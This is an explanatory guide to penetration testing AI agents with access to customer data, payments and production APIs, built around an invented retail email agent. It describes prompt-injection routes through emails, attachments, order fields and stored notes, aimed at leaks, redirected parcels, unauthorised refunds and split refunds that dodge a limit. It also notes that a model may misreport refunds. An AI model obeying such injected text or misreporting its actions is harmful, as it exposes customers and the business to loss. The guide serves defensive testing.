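# Penetration testing of AI agents that reach customer data, payments and production APIs, and retesting after fixes

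## What a penetration test of an AI agent is

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. The owner and the testers agree on what the testers may touch, and the testers then try to get past the system's defences as a real intruder would. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read data and take actions through tools. When the target is an agent, the testers try to make it, or the systems behind it, do what an attacker would want, such as reveal a stranger's address or pay out money.

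Penetration testing is older than AI agents. In its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described it as mimicking real attacks, often on real systems and data. Assessors mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one would. They aim to prove that a weakness exists and show what an attacker could do with it. NIST's shorter glossary definition of *penetration testing* describes assessors as "typically working under specific constraints". Agreeing on those constraints is a large part of the work when an agent has access to customers' money.

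"Human-led" means that people choose which of an attacker's goals to pursue, follow up surprising results, and judge how much a successful attack would matter to the business. NIST notes that manual work can find new or obscure weaknesses that automated scanners miss, though far more slowly. Guidance to PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, which SECURITM reproduces, likewise calls penetration testing "a highly manual process" in which the tester often chains several exploits together. Tools still do much of the repetitive work, such as sending one attack two hundred times with small changes, but someone has to specify what they should look for. Suppose an agent refuses to give out a customer's address but names the town while apologising. A good tester notices, wonders whether a surname and town would be enough to pass the identity check on the company's telephone helpline,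 and changes the test plan accordingly. AI-driven tools may come to do more of this, and a test that uses them is still human-led if people set the goals and check the results.

### Scans, benchmarks and red teaming

A vulnerability scan automatically identifies the software and settings on each machine and checks them against a database of known weaknesses. It is quick and good at finding missing patches and outdated versions. NIST warns that scanners report many weaknesses that do not exist and that, because they rate each weakness in isolation, they can miss a serious attack route that combines several low-rated ones. Scans probably miss more when the target is an agent. A scan might find an old library on the agent's server, but no database of known flaws has an entry for a refund function that pays out against any order number, because that mistake exists only in one company's design.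 In *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a presentation for the council that maintains the card standard, Young advises using penetration tests to complement scans, not to replace them.

A model benchmark runs a fixed set of tasks and attacks and counts the outcomes. Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, a leading benchmark for agents. It has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, according to *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a web summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's 2025 guide. The tasks run in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking. In each scenario, the agent encounters data containing malicious instructions while doing a legitimate task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

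Such a score lets a buyer compare two models under the same conditions. It doesn't cover the buyer's own tools, permissions or approval rules, because the simulation didn't include them. Published attacks also become outdated. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that government red teamers wrote new attacks for an October 2024 model, and these succeeded far more often than the benchmark's own. A good result against published attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist an attacker who adapts.

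Red teaming is the loosest of these terms. It began in military war-gaming, where a red team played the enemy, and for AI systems it now includes probing for harmful, biased or unsafe output as well as for ways to break in. A red team might show that a shop's agent will insult a customer when provoked, which matters to the shop but gives an attacker no access. An exercise confined to the chat window also cannot show whether the payment system would process a request that the agent should not have made.

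The terms "penetration testing" and "AI red teaming" overlap in practice. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an open reference for security practitioners, first distinguishes conventional penetration testing from AI red teaming. It later describes penetration tests of agents across four layers, only one of which is the model's reasoning, and recommends combining the two. A buyer will learn more from what the testers plan to attempt than from what the proposal calls the test.

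### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use. The model plans a step, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs a person. Anthropic develops the Claude models, but the description would fit most agents.

The model itself only produces text. Any effect that text has on the world goes through the harness, the ordinary software around the model that holds its permissions, runs its tool calls and applies approval rules. Anthropic uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under, while United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes all the software and configuration through which the model receives context, uses tools and keeps track of its work. The wider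 definition suits a security test better because an attacker can abuse any part of the harness.

A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a database lookup or a refund. Many tools work through an API, an interface that one program uses to send requests to another. A production API acts on the live system that serves customers. Memory is the notes that the harness stores in one session and puts back into the model's input in a later one. Credentials are the keys and tokens that prove to other systems that a request comes from the agent. Tools, memory and credentials make an agent worth attacking. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents gather user data, company data and API keys in one place. It adds that attackers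 can steal keys that organisations share between several agents or never change.

### An invented agent

The worked examples all use one invented agent, which answers a retailer's customer emails. It can look up orders and addresses, and it can change delivery addresses through a production API. It can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval, and it queues larger ones for a person to approve. It also keeps notes on customers between sessions. The $200 limit and all other figures for this agent are invented. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This agent arguably goes beyond that advice, which gives the retailer a good reason to test it.

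Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. In the retailer's design, the following happens.

1. The mail system passes the email to the harness, which matches the sender's address to a customer account.
2. The harness assembles the model's input. This contains the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the tools, any stored notes on the customer, and the email.
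3. The model produces a request to look up the order. The harness checks that the order belongs to the matched account, runs the lookup with the agent's credentials, and adds the result to the model's input as more text. The record holds the item, its price of $60 (invented), the delivery address and a free-text field for delivery instructions.
4. The model produces a request to refund $60. The harness compares the amount with the limit and sends the request to the payment system. A request for $240 (also invented) would go into the staff queue and wait there.
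5. The payment system confirms the refund, the model drafts a reply, and the harness sends it.
6. The model writes a short note about the broken kettle and the refund. The harness stores it, and the note will be part of the model's input the next time this customer writes.

That is how the retailer believes its agent works. A penetration test checks whether the harness actually makes the check in step 3 every time and for every tool. Step 1 may also be weak, because every later step relies on the sender being who the address suggests, and people can forge sender addresses where the mail system does not verify them.

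### Prompt injection

By step 4 the model's input holds text from the retailer's developers, the customer, whoever filled in the delivery instructions, and the agent's own earlier notes. Anyone who controls part of that input can try prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can send this text to the agent, for instance in an email that poses as a message from the retailer's head office (direct injection), or put it in data the agent reads, such as the delivery-instructions field or an attachment (indirect injection).

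In the indirect form, the attacker needs no access to the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Memory can make this worse, because if an injection influences a note that the agent stores, the attacker's text may reappear in the input weeks later, in a session that looks innocent.

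SQL injection is a similar problem in older software. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database cannot interpret a visitor's text as an instruction. A language model has no such separation. It receives a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one, so the retailer's rule about refunds and a stranger's sentence in an address field reach it as the same kind of input.

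David C accepts that developers can make attacks harder by marking the untrusted parts of the input or training the model to prioritise the developers' instructions. But he doubts that any such technique will eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, and he warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" it. Anthropic has a commercial incentive to sound confident about the agents it sells, but it concedes that even its layered safeguards together are no guarantee.

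### Why the boundary must also stand outside the model

The boundary separates what the agent should be able to read or do for a given person from what it should not, and includes the controls that enforce this separation. If the retailer states the $200 limit only in the standing instructions, the model reads it as text alongside any text from an attacker, which can override it. OWASP AI Exchange states that controls that exist only in a system prompt "are not enforced against injection". If the harness or the payment system compares the amount with the limit in ordinary code, the limit holds whatever the model writes.

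Security engineers have long called this danger the confused deputy problem, in which someone with fewer privileges induces a privileged program to act on their behalf. David C considers language models inherently confusable deputies, and he asks designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. The remedy is then to restrict what those tools will do. Under a rule he cites from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. An email from one customer could then lead to lookups and changes only on that customer's account, whatever the email contained.

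However, outer controls can't stop every harmful action. A $150 refund (an invented figure) is within the limit whether the customer's kettle is broken or the customer made that up. An address change looks the same to the API whether it came from the account holder's request or from injected text. In these cases, the outcome depends largely on how the model responds to the text it reads, so its resistance to manipulation is also worth testing and improving. The outer controls limit the loss when that resistance fails.

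Some attack routes hardly involve persuading the model. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets and relies on a third-party scheduling component, which an attacker compromises. The agent keeps using authorisation decisions it cached at start-up, so the attacker reaches account functions that should have required a fresh check, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Testers would miss this route if they only sent the agent emails designed to manipulate it.

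### The sequence of a test

NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers return from attack to discovery as they learn more about the system from each successful attack. OWASP AI Exchange adds repairs and a retest. A test of an agent should include these two steps, because a fix that blocks one wording of an attack may not block others.

For the retail agent, the work starts with the scope, a written list of the systems, identities, inputs and actions that testers may and may not test. For example, the scope would specify whether testers may attack the payment system itself or only the agent's access to it. The retailer and the testers then agree on the rules of engagement, which cover dates, accounts, limits, forbidden actions, stop conditions and contacts. The testers begin the attack only after that, working from objectives such as obtaining a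 refund on somebody else's order.

Each weakness that the testers demonstrate becomes a finding in the report, with the attack's route, its consequence and the evidence. The report also gives a reproduction rate, the share of repeated runs in which the same attack succeeds, because a model can respond differently to the same email. The retailer then makes a fix, which removes the cause of the weakness, or a mitigation, which makes the weakness harder to exploit but leaves its cause in place. In the retest, the testers try the same attack again, along with close variants. The retailer can rerun the attacks that run automatically as regression tests after every later change to the agent.

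## Setting the scope

The scope limits what the testers may attack, and therefore what the retailer can learn from the test. An agent's reach depends more on its credentials and on who can put text into its input than on its web addresses. A list of addresses is a reasonable first draft of the scope for a website, but it leaves out both of these. So the retailer should first list what the agent can reach, decide which outcomes it can't accept, and then agree with the testers how much of this they can cover in the time it has paid for.

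### Listing what the agent can reach

OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to list an agent's tools, data sources, trust boundaries and external inputs before attacking anything. The retailer's own engineers can compile most of this list, probably more cheaply than hired testers.

They begin with the identities the agent acts under. The invented agent has a mailbox account, a login to the order database, a token for the address-change API and a key for the payment system. It also acts for whichever customer the harness has matched to an email, but it uses the same order database login for every customer. Only the harness's check stops one customer from reaching another's orders, and the list should record that. *AI Principles*, from PCI SSC, the council that maintains the card industry's security standard, recommends giving an AI system its own credentials, which the owner can track and revoke.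 If the agent uses the warehouse software's login instead, the list should also include everything that login can open.

Next, the engineers record what each tool reads, what it changes, and what its credential would permit if somebody used it directly, without going through the harness. Every entry here is invented.

| Tool | Reads | Changes | What its credential also permits |
|---|---|---|---|
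| Order lookup | Orders, names, addresses, delivery instructions | Nothing | Reading every customer's orders |
| Address change | The current delivery address | The delivery address of an order not yet sent | Changing the email address on an account |
| Refund | Payment status | Pays up to $200, queues larger amounts | Refunds of any size |
| Notes | Notes on the matched customer | Adds and rewrites notes | Reading and rewriting notes on all customers |
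| Mail | Incoming emails and attachments | Sends replies | Sending to any address |

The last column usually takes some investigation to fill in, because a tool's design documents describe its purpose, and what its credential can do is shown only in the permission settings. The column also shows how much damage would follow if the harness failed.

The third list covers every store of customer data, including the order database and the notes, but also the mailbox, the approval queue and the logs, which are easier to overlook. In *AI pentest scoping playbook*, a personal blog post, the practitioner Devansh points out that logs of what users asked can themselves be personal data. For agents that search an index of documents instead of a database, OWASP AI Exchange suggests checking that a document deleted at the source also disappears from the index and any cache.

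Finally, the scope lists the inputs an outsider can influence. For the retailer's agent, these are the text of an email, its attachments, the delivery-instructions field on an order, and the agent's stored notes. Outsiders can't edit the notes directly, but the list includes them because the model writes them after reading customers' emails.

The lists will also show whether the agent has a risky combination of inputs and access. In 2026 PCI SSC published guidance on AI in payment environments. Help Net Security's *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions involving cardholder data* (2026) reports that the council advises against combining sensitive data, external communications and unrestricted untrusted input in one AI system. Where a workflow needs all three, the council recommends dividing the work among agents with different permissions. The invented agent has all three, since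 it reads strangers' emails, looks up addresses and sends replies. Redesigning it may be sensible, but in the meantime the test should check whether text in a stranger's email can make the agent email out a customer's data.

### Outcomes that must not happen

A scope that lists only web addresses can miss an attack that uses each system as its designers intended. Suppose a stranger's email leads the agent to refund somebody else's order. The mail server delivers a valid email, the order database accepts a valid login, and the payment system processes a valid refund request. Testers who examine each system separately could report all three as sound.

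It is better to start from the harm. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), a guide from a firm that sells such tests, suggests that buyers ask "What's the worst that could happen" and then have the testers try to bring it about. OWASP AI Exchange calls a similar method goal-level red teaming, in which testers choose an attacker's objective and pursue it across several sessions and routes. The retailer settles on four forbidden outcomes:

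1. The agent discloses a customer's personal data to someone else.
2. The agent redirects a parcel without the account holder's request.
3. The agent refunds an order that doesn't belong to the person asking.
4. The agent pays out more than $200 on one order without a person's approval.

The fourth outcome refers to the total refunded on an order, so two refunds of $150 (invented) count as a breach. If it referred to "a refund over $200", splitting the same amount into two refunds would not count as a breach. The third outcome leaves out customers who lie about their own kettles, because that problem existed long before shops used agents and is a question for the refund policy.

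Each outcome also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reply. A model can write "I have refunded you" when no refund took place, and it can make a refund without mentioning it. The evidence is an entry in the payment system for the refund outcomes and the address on the order for the redirected parcel. OWASP AI Exchange likewise describes checks on downstream systems as typically more effective than scanning what the model wrote.

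The retailer still needs to list the systems that may be attacked, because the scope is also the testers' written permission. A tester given only the goal "get a refund" might reasonably attack the payment processor's own network. Devansh recommends recording the owner, version and environment of every component in scope, and listing what is excluded.

### Four layers and a minimum for each

Even in a test designed around outcomes, testers can still rely too heavily on what they know best. Those skilled at manipulating models, for example, will tend to focus on the model. The OWASP AI Exchange divides an agent into four layers, which the retailer can use to check the plan for gaps.

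- **Model reasoning.** Testers try prompt injection and attempt to replace the agent's goal with their own. For the retailer's agent, they would do this through the four outside inputs.
- **Tool execution.** Testers try to call tools the agent shouldn't use, get past the checks on a call, or alter its parameters, for instance by changing an order number. They should send some of these requests straight to the access controls, without the model, because a polite refusal from the model proves nothing about the controls behind it.
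- **Infrastructure.** This layer includes the API gateway (the server that admits or rejects requests), the storage of keys, and the logs. Testers check whether an agent under attack can suppress or alter its own log entries.
- **Communication between agents.** Testers tamper with messages, or pretend to be another agent that the target trusts.

The retailer has only one agent, so the fourth layer may be empty. Before recording that, the retailer should check whether the courier or the payment processor answers messages with an agent of its own, since either agent would be part of that layer.

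OWASP AI Exchange also advises setting the minimum coverage in advance, meaning which layers the testers will attack, how deeply, and with how many different attacks. Agreeing on this minimum prevents the testers from dropping a layer they find tedious and the retailer from complaining afterwards that they skipped something it never paid for. For the invented agent, the minimum might be ten combinations of input and outcome at half a day each, direct requests to every tool that changes something, and an inspection of the logs.

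Testers should report whatever they leave out. OWASP AI Exchange states that "coverage gaps are findings". A gap isn't a demonstrated weakness, so it is probably clearer to list untested areas separately. The list should still be prominent, since a reader who sees no finding about attachments will otherwise assume that attachments are safe.

### Sixteen pairs and ten days

Four outside inputs and four forbidden outcomes make 16 pairs, such as "an attachment leads the agent to redirect a parcel" and "a stored note leads it to disclose an address". The retailer has bought ten tester-days, and the testers estimate half a day for each pair (both figures invented). They need three days for direct API tests and two for the report. That leaves five days, enough for ten pairs, and they will record the other six as untested. The retailer could buy three more days to have all 16 tested.

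The testers can choose the ten pairs by asking three questions about each. How easily can an outsider reach the input? How much would the outcome cost, and could the retailer reverse it? Would ordinary code outside the model stop the outcome, and will the direct API tests check that code anyway? The ten pairs should also cover every input and every outcome at least once. One defensible selection follows.

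| Input | Discloses customer data | Redirects a parcel | Refunds someone else's order | Pays over $200 without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email text | Test | Test | Test | Test |
| Attachments | Test | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Delivery instructions | Test | Test | Test | Untested |
| Stored notes | Test | Test | Untested | Untested |

Email text gets all four tests because anyone can send an email. The payment limit gets only one text test because the testers will attack the harness's check on the amount during the three API days. They use that test to see whether an email can get the agent to bypass the limit, for example by prompting a series of small refunds.

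The delivery-instructions field gets three tests because its text comes from the retailer's own database, so a filter on incoming mail would never inspect it. The notes get two tests because an injected instruction can stay there for weeks. OWASP AI Exchange rates findings partly by whether they persist across sessions and whether anyone can undo the harm, and both criteria work just as well for ranking pairs before testing.

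This plan is weakest on attachments. It tests them only once because the same people send emails and attachments, so an attack that works in one will often work in the other. But separate software extracts the text from an attachment, and the mail filter may not cover it. If attacks in email text fail only because the filter catches them, the testers have learned little about attachments. The scope should therefore let the testers exchange pairs during the test, provided they record the change. If they finish another pair early, they should test an attachment pair next.

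"Test" in the table means half a day of attempts. A pair that survives this could still fail against a determined fraudster, who may be willing to keep trying for a fortnight.

### What the testers get, and whom they may try to fool

The retailer must decide whether to show the testers the system prompt, the tool definitions and the harness code. Access saves time, because without it the testers could spend three of their ten days discovering that an address-change tool exists. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP02 Conduct context-aware penetration testing with multi-agent attack simulation* recommends giving the testing system target addresses, login details, source code and documentation before it starts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is promoting its own automated testing tool in that document, but the advice applies just as well to human testers with a fixed number of days.

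A test without access shows how much an outsider could work out in the same short time, which some buyers want to know. But it is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could learn in six months, and former members of the retailer's engineering team have already seen the prompt. Giving testers access means that the retailer hands confidential code to another company, and the testers may build an attack on a detail that few outsiders would ever discover. They can address the second problem by marking each finding that relied on inside knowledge and trying it again without that knowledge. Access seems the better choice for a test as short as ten days, and the direct API tests are hardly possible without it.

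The retailer could also restrict the test to one workflow, such as refunds. This costs less and lets the testers examine the workflow in more depth, and it makes sense when only that workflow has changed. But workflows can share notes and credentials. For example, a note that the agent writes during a refund conversation goes into its input when the same customer later asks about an address. AWS lists testing components in isolation as a common error because it misses failures between them. Its example is a system of several agents, but shared notes and credentials create a similar problem within a single agent. A retailer that tests only refunds should at least keep in scope every input, note and credential that refunds share with the rest of the agent.

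It is harder to decide whether the scope should include approval staff. Refunds above $200 need approval from a person working through a queue, so that person is part of the boundary. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing whether false urgency, confusion or a high volume of requests can get an action past reviewers who would normally stop it. PCI SSC's guidance, as Help Net Security describes it, also warns that reviewers who trust AI output too much can overlook mistakes. But staff haven't agreed to let testers deceive them, and a clerk who fails may fear for her job. Devansh gives social engineering of employees as an example of what a scope might exclude.

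The testers can examine what the approval screen shows without deceiving anyone. If it shows only the model's summary of the request, an attacker who controls the summary largely controls the decision. If it also shows the order and payment history from the retailer's own records, the clerk can check the summary against them. The retailer could also tell staff to expect a test sometime that month, and ask for results by team rather than by name. If staff are in scope, the last column of the table deserves more than one test.

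### Permission from suppliers

The retailer can authorise attacks only on what it controls. Its agent probably runs on another company's model and another company's servers, and it pays refunds through a third. Devansh includes in his scoping questions whether the buyer has the legal right to test the system at all. The retailer should answer that for each of these:

- the **model provider**, which will receive every attack the testers send through the agent and might mistake them for real abuse
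- the **cloud host**, whose machines the retailer shares with other customers
- the **payment processor**, because even a small test refund passes through its live systems unless it offers a separate test environment
- the **suppliers of tools and connectors**, including the mail service and any third-party component that the harness calls

Someone at the retailer should find each supplier's current testing policy and save a dated copy. They should check whether the supplier allows this kind of test, whether it wants notice, which methods it forbids, how much traffic it will accept, and whether permission extends to a testing firm or only to the account holder. Policies change, so the retailer should check again shortly before the start date. If a policy doesn't mention agents or prompt injection, getting a written answer from the supplier is safer than guessing. If a supplier refuses, the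 testers stay on the retailer's side of the connection and add the supplier's side to the untested list.

For card payments, the retailer has some leverage. Since 31 March 2025, requirement 11.4.7 of PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, version 4.0.1, 2024) has obliged providers that serve many customers on shared systems to support those customers' external penetration tests. A provider can comply by giving customers prompt access to run their own tests, or by supplying evidence of equivalent testing on the infrastructure they use. The evidence can be redacted, but it must prove that the provider met the standard's requirements for external testing and for correcting the problems found. The retailer may therefore receive a document instead of permission to test. The requirement applies only to service providers under the standard, and a model provider that never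 handles card data may not be one.

A company that uses a well-known model still needs to test its agents. Schellman notes that an established provider secures its own API endpoints and network, while the customer must protect its keys, handle the model's output safely and keep logs. A company that hosts a model itself must also secure access to it, and one that trains or fine-tunes a model should have testers examine the training data and check whether the model leaks it. Schellman wrote this in 2024, before most companies had agents that could pay refunds, but the division of responsibility still looks right.

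### When payment-card rules apply

PCI DSS protects cardholder data and sensitive authentication data. Cardholder data means the card number, plus the holder's name, expiry date and service code when they appear with it. Sensitive authentication data means the full contents of the magnetic stripe or chip, the printed verification code and the PIN. PCI SSC applies the standard to any system, including an AI agent, that stores, processes or transmits either kind of data, has unrestricted connections to a system that does, or could affect the security of the data.

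The first is easy to overlook. The retailer's agent has no reason to handle card numbers, but sooner or later a customer will type one into an email. The number will then be in the mailbox, in the model's input and possibly in the logs and notes. When card data arrives through a channel not meant for it, PCI SSC lets the company either bring the channel into scope and secure it to the standard, or securely delete the data and take measures to stop the channel being used that way again. For an agent, that means at the least removing card numbers before the harness passes an email to the model. The testers can check this with a number that belongs to no real card.

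Encryption doesn't automatically take an agent out of scope either. Many merchants replace card numbers with tokens, substitute values that are useless elsewhere. But according to Help Net Security, the 2026 guidance treats an agent as having access to readable card data if it can read tokens and call a tool that converts them back. The guidance also recommends explicit human approval for any action an agent takes on readable card data. This is one reason to list the agent's tools before settling the PCI scope, since the order database might hold only tokens while a forgotten tool turns them back into card numbers.

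The third route is the most likely for the retailer. Its refund tool may need only an order reference and never touch a card number, but the agent is still in scope if an attacker who took it over could weaken the protection of card data elsewhere. PCI SSC counts a component as out of scope only if it is isolated so well that it couldn't affect that data even when compromised. If nothing separates the agent's network from the payment systems, the whole network is in scope.

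Requirement 11.4.1 sets a minimum for testing systems in scope. The company must document a method that covers the whole perimeter of the card-data environment and its critical systems. Testers must work from inside and outside the network, attack both applications and network components, and check any isolation the company relies on to keep systems out of scope. After the company corrects the problems they find, requirement 11.4.4 calls for another test.

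The two scopes won't match exactly. PCI DSS protects card data, so a stranger who tricks the agent into refunding another customer's order may cost the retailer money without exposing anything the standard covers. A home address isn't card data either. A test that satisfies only the card rules could leave out three or even all four of the retailer's forbidden outcomes. The card brands and the company's acquirer, the bank that handles its card payments, decide whether it must comply at all. The 2026 guidance on AI is optional, and the standard takes precedence wherever the two differ (PCI SSC, 2026). To reduce its PCI scope, a retailer can follow the council's earlier suggestion in *AI Principles* and give the agent payment tokens or shortened card numbers wherever it doesn't need full ones.

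### Common scoping errors

The best-known error is to test only the chat window, or in the retailer's case only the inbox. That test would miss a payment key that permits refunds of any size. Devansh criticizes firms that run a few prompt-injection tests and "declare victory", though he gives no figures for how common this is. He also describes the reverse error, in which testers treat the product as an ordinary web application, find the usual flaws, and never try to manipulate the model.

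A subtler error is to test a copy of the agent with weaker permissions. Suppose the retailer gives the testers a copy whose payment key can't issue refunds. Every refund attack then fails, so the report shows no refund weakness even though the production agent may have one. OWASP AI Exchange advises using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. Testers can work on a copy, and for safety they often should, but its permissions must match those in production.

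Sending attacks straight to the model is also a mistake when the live agent has filters in front of it. The results may overstate the danger, because customers' emails would have to pass those filters before they reached the model.

Many scopes cover only single messages. An agent that refuses a request in the first email may agree by the tenth, after the tester has reframed it slightly each time. OWASP AI Exchange warns that resistance to one message doesn't predict resistance over a session. Testing an email agent over many messages affects the schedule as much as the budget. Half a day of work on one pair might consist of twenty emails spread over a week, so ten tester-days may need three or four weeks of access.

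Agents change quickly. If the retailer adds a gift-card tool after signing the scope but before testing starts, the testers have no permission to test it, and readers of the report may assume they did. The scope should include a date and the versions of the model, prompt and tools, and somebody should compare these with the running system on the morning the test begins.

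## Testing safely around real customers, money and production systems

After agreeing on the scope, the retailer has to decide whether the testers will attack the live agent or a staging copy, which runs the same software but serves no customers. The choice affects how much harm the test can do and how far its results apply to the live agent.

### Staging or production

A successful attack on a staging copy pays out no real money and exposes no real customer's address, so testers can repeat a refund attack hundreds of times or leave a hostile note in the agent's memory for a week to see what happens. But a copy rarely matches production exactly. Its results can be misleading if it has weaker permissions or missing filters, both common scoping errors, or if its data is too clean. A copy filled with fifty tidy orders, for example, won't include the old order with a whole email thread pasted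 into its delivery-instructions field, which is the sort of record that might confuse the model.

It is safer to fill the copy with synthetic records that are as messy as the real ones. Real orders would solve the data problem, but they would also give the testers access to real addresses again.

Testing in production avoids these differences, but a successful attack there does the damage it was meant to demonstrate. The retailer can correct a changed address or recover some refunds, but it can't take back a customer's address once the agent has emailed it to someone else. Even failed attacks can do harm, for example by filling the approval queue so that real customers wait longer for their money.

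For most buyers, the best design is probably to run nearly all the attacks in a copy that matches production and confirm a few in production itself.

1. Engineers build the copy with the same model, prompt, tools, permissions and filters as the live agent. They put synthetic customers in it and connect it to a test version of the payment system.
2. They compare the two installations. They export the permission settings of every credential from both, then send both the same twenty ordinary emails from test customers and compare the tool calls. OWASP AI Exchange recommends confirming that controls work under normal conditions first, because otherwise testers can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.
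3. The testers run the full set of attacks in the copy.
4. They repeat a few of them in production, against test customers only.

Testers should repeat in production some of the attacks that failed in the copy as well as those that worked, because the copy may have hidden some weaknesses and exaggerated others. For example, if attacks succeeded on four of the ten pairs of input and outcome that the retailer chose to test (an invented result), the testers should repeat those four in production, along with two or three that failed. The best failures to repeat are those stopped by a control that the engineers couldn't fully compare between the copy and production, such as a mail filter that another company runs.

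Testers confirming a weakness in production should stop at the first proof, such as one leaked test address. However, a few failed attempts don't show that the weakness is absent. An attack that works one time in ten will fail three times in a row about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so testers should measure the reproduction rate in the copy of the production system. Some weaknesses don't require a live attack to prove. For example, someone can read the payment key's permission settings to show that it permits refunds of any size.

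### Live tests of financial firms in the EU

The European Union's *Digital Operational Resilience Act* (DORA, 2022) requires financial firms that regulators select to carry out a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, although a regulator can ask for a longer or shorter interval. The test must take place "on live production systems" that support critical or important functions. In a threat-led test, the testers imitate the methods of real attackers who seem to threaten the firm, according to the definition that Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, quotes in its publication *DORA*. The act also lists ordinary penetration tests in its general testing programme, but the rule about live systems applies to threat-led tests.

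*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. They cover, among others, systemically important banks and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the previous two years. Regulators can excuse a firm whose risks don't justify the test. The requirement doesn't apply to the invented retailer because it isn't a financial firm.

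The Commission justifies live testing on the grounds that an ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation, while a threat-led test also covers a firm's people and processes. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, because security staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. Those staff don't normally watch a staging copy, so a test there can't show whether they would notice an intruder.

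The Commission also warns that live tests can crash systems or cause data to be lost, changed or disclosed, and it requires safeguards that would be hard to fit into a ten-day test. The regulator approves the test plan. External testers normally need five references and insurance against their own negligence, and their manager needs at least five years' experience. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly progress reports. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it endangers data or services. Testers may not make uncontrolled changes to data, deliberately interrupt critical functions or stray outside the scope.

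DORA therefore gives a good reason to confirm some results in production, but a weak one for a small retailer to run its whole test there. The retailer can still borrow the idea of secrecy by not telling its fraud team which day the production attacks will happen, so that it learns whether the team notices 20 unusual refund requests. The Commission's rules require that the control team be told of any detection and contain the response if it escalates. The retailer similarly needs someone who knows about the test and can step in before the fraud team freezes accounts or calls the police.

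### Test customers and marked records

The rules of engagement set out these precautions as written conditions. Devansh recommends that the written authorisation include names, signatures and dates. The rest of the rules should be specific enough for a tester to tell whether the next step is allowed.

The testers should begin with two synthetic customers, an attacker and a victim, and control each through a separate account. With a single account, they could show that the agent makes mistakes, but not that it lets one person reach another's data. Each customer should have a few orders, an address and some stored notes. In production, both should sign up normally so that they get the same permissions as any other customer. The testers must use the victim's exact order number and never guess at neighbouring ones, which belong to real people. If they want to show that the agent will redirect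 a parcel, the parcel should contain something cheap, and both addresses should belong to the retailer.

The victim's records also need marks, meaning invented details that appear nowhere else. If a made-up house name from the victim's delivery address turns up in a reply to the attacker, that proves a leak. Using different marks in the order database, the stored notes and the approval queue helps testers identify which store the data came from.

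Searching only the replies for these marks would miss some leaks. The agent might paraphrase, or name the victim's town but not the house, so each record should contain several marked details and someone should read a sample of replies. Testers should also search the tool results the harness passed to the model. OWASP AI Exchange counts it as a failure when a search tool returns unauthorised documents, even if the model declines to use them, because the data has already crossed the boundary. An order lookup that returns the victim's address to the attacker's session should count as a finding for the same reason.

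### Limits on money and requests

Many payment processors offer a sandbox, a test environment that accepts payment and refund requests without moving money. Testers should run most refund attacks there, using a key with the same permissions as the live one. A sandbox may lack the processor's live fraud checks, which is one reason to confirm a few refunds with real money.

The retailer can calculate its exposure by multiplying the number of refund attempts by the largest refund each could win. If testers made 300 attempts and each won a $200 refund, the retailer would pay out $60,000. Using test orders for a $1 item would limit the total to $300, and the money would go back to a card that the retailer holds.

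The $300 figure is correct only if nobody can get back more than they paid. In the retailer's design, the harness checks a refund against the $200 limit but not against the price of the order. If the payment system doesn't check the price either, a $1 order could yield a $200 refund, and the exposure would be $60,000 again. An attack that got past the limit could cost even more, because the payment key permits refunds of any size. The testers should therefore first check in the sandbox whether a refund can exceed the price, and report it as a finding if it can. Either way, the live test needs a spending cap outside the agent. For example, the retailer could pay test refunds from a separate account that holds $300 and has no overdraft.

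Small orders are also a weak test because a model might refund $1 more readily than $200, and a $1 refund doesn't test whether the approval limit works. Attacks on the limit need realistic amounts, so they should stay in the sandbox.

The rules should also limit the number of requests per hour. The retailer pays model fees for every email to the agent, and every refund request above the refund limit goes to a clerk. An hourly limit also reduces how many attempts go through before the testers can be stopped. If they make 60 attempts an hour and it takes 15 minutes to stop them, another 15 will go through. If refunds can't exceed the price, those 15 would cost up to $3,000 at $200 each, or up to $15 at $1 each.

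### Stopping the test and tracing what happened

The testers and the retailer should agree in advance on what will stop the test, because people in the middle of a promising attack are poor judges of when to give up. For the production part of this test, the testers stop at once if:

- a real customer's data appears in anything they can see
- the agent sends an email, a refund or a parcel to anybody except the test customers
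- total spending reaches the cap
- the agent's replies to real customers slow down or start to fail
- the agent takes an action that they can't trace to one of their own requests

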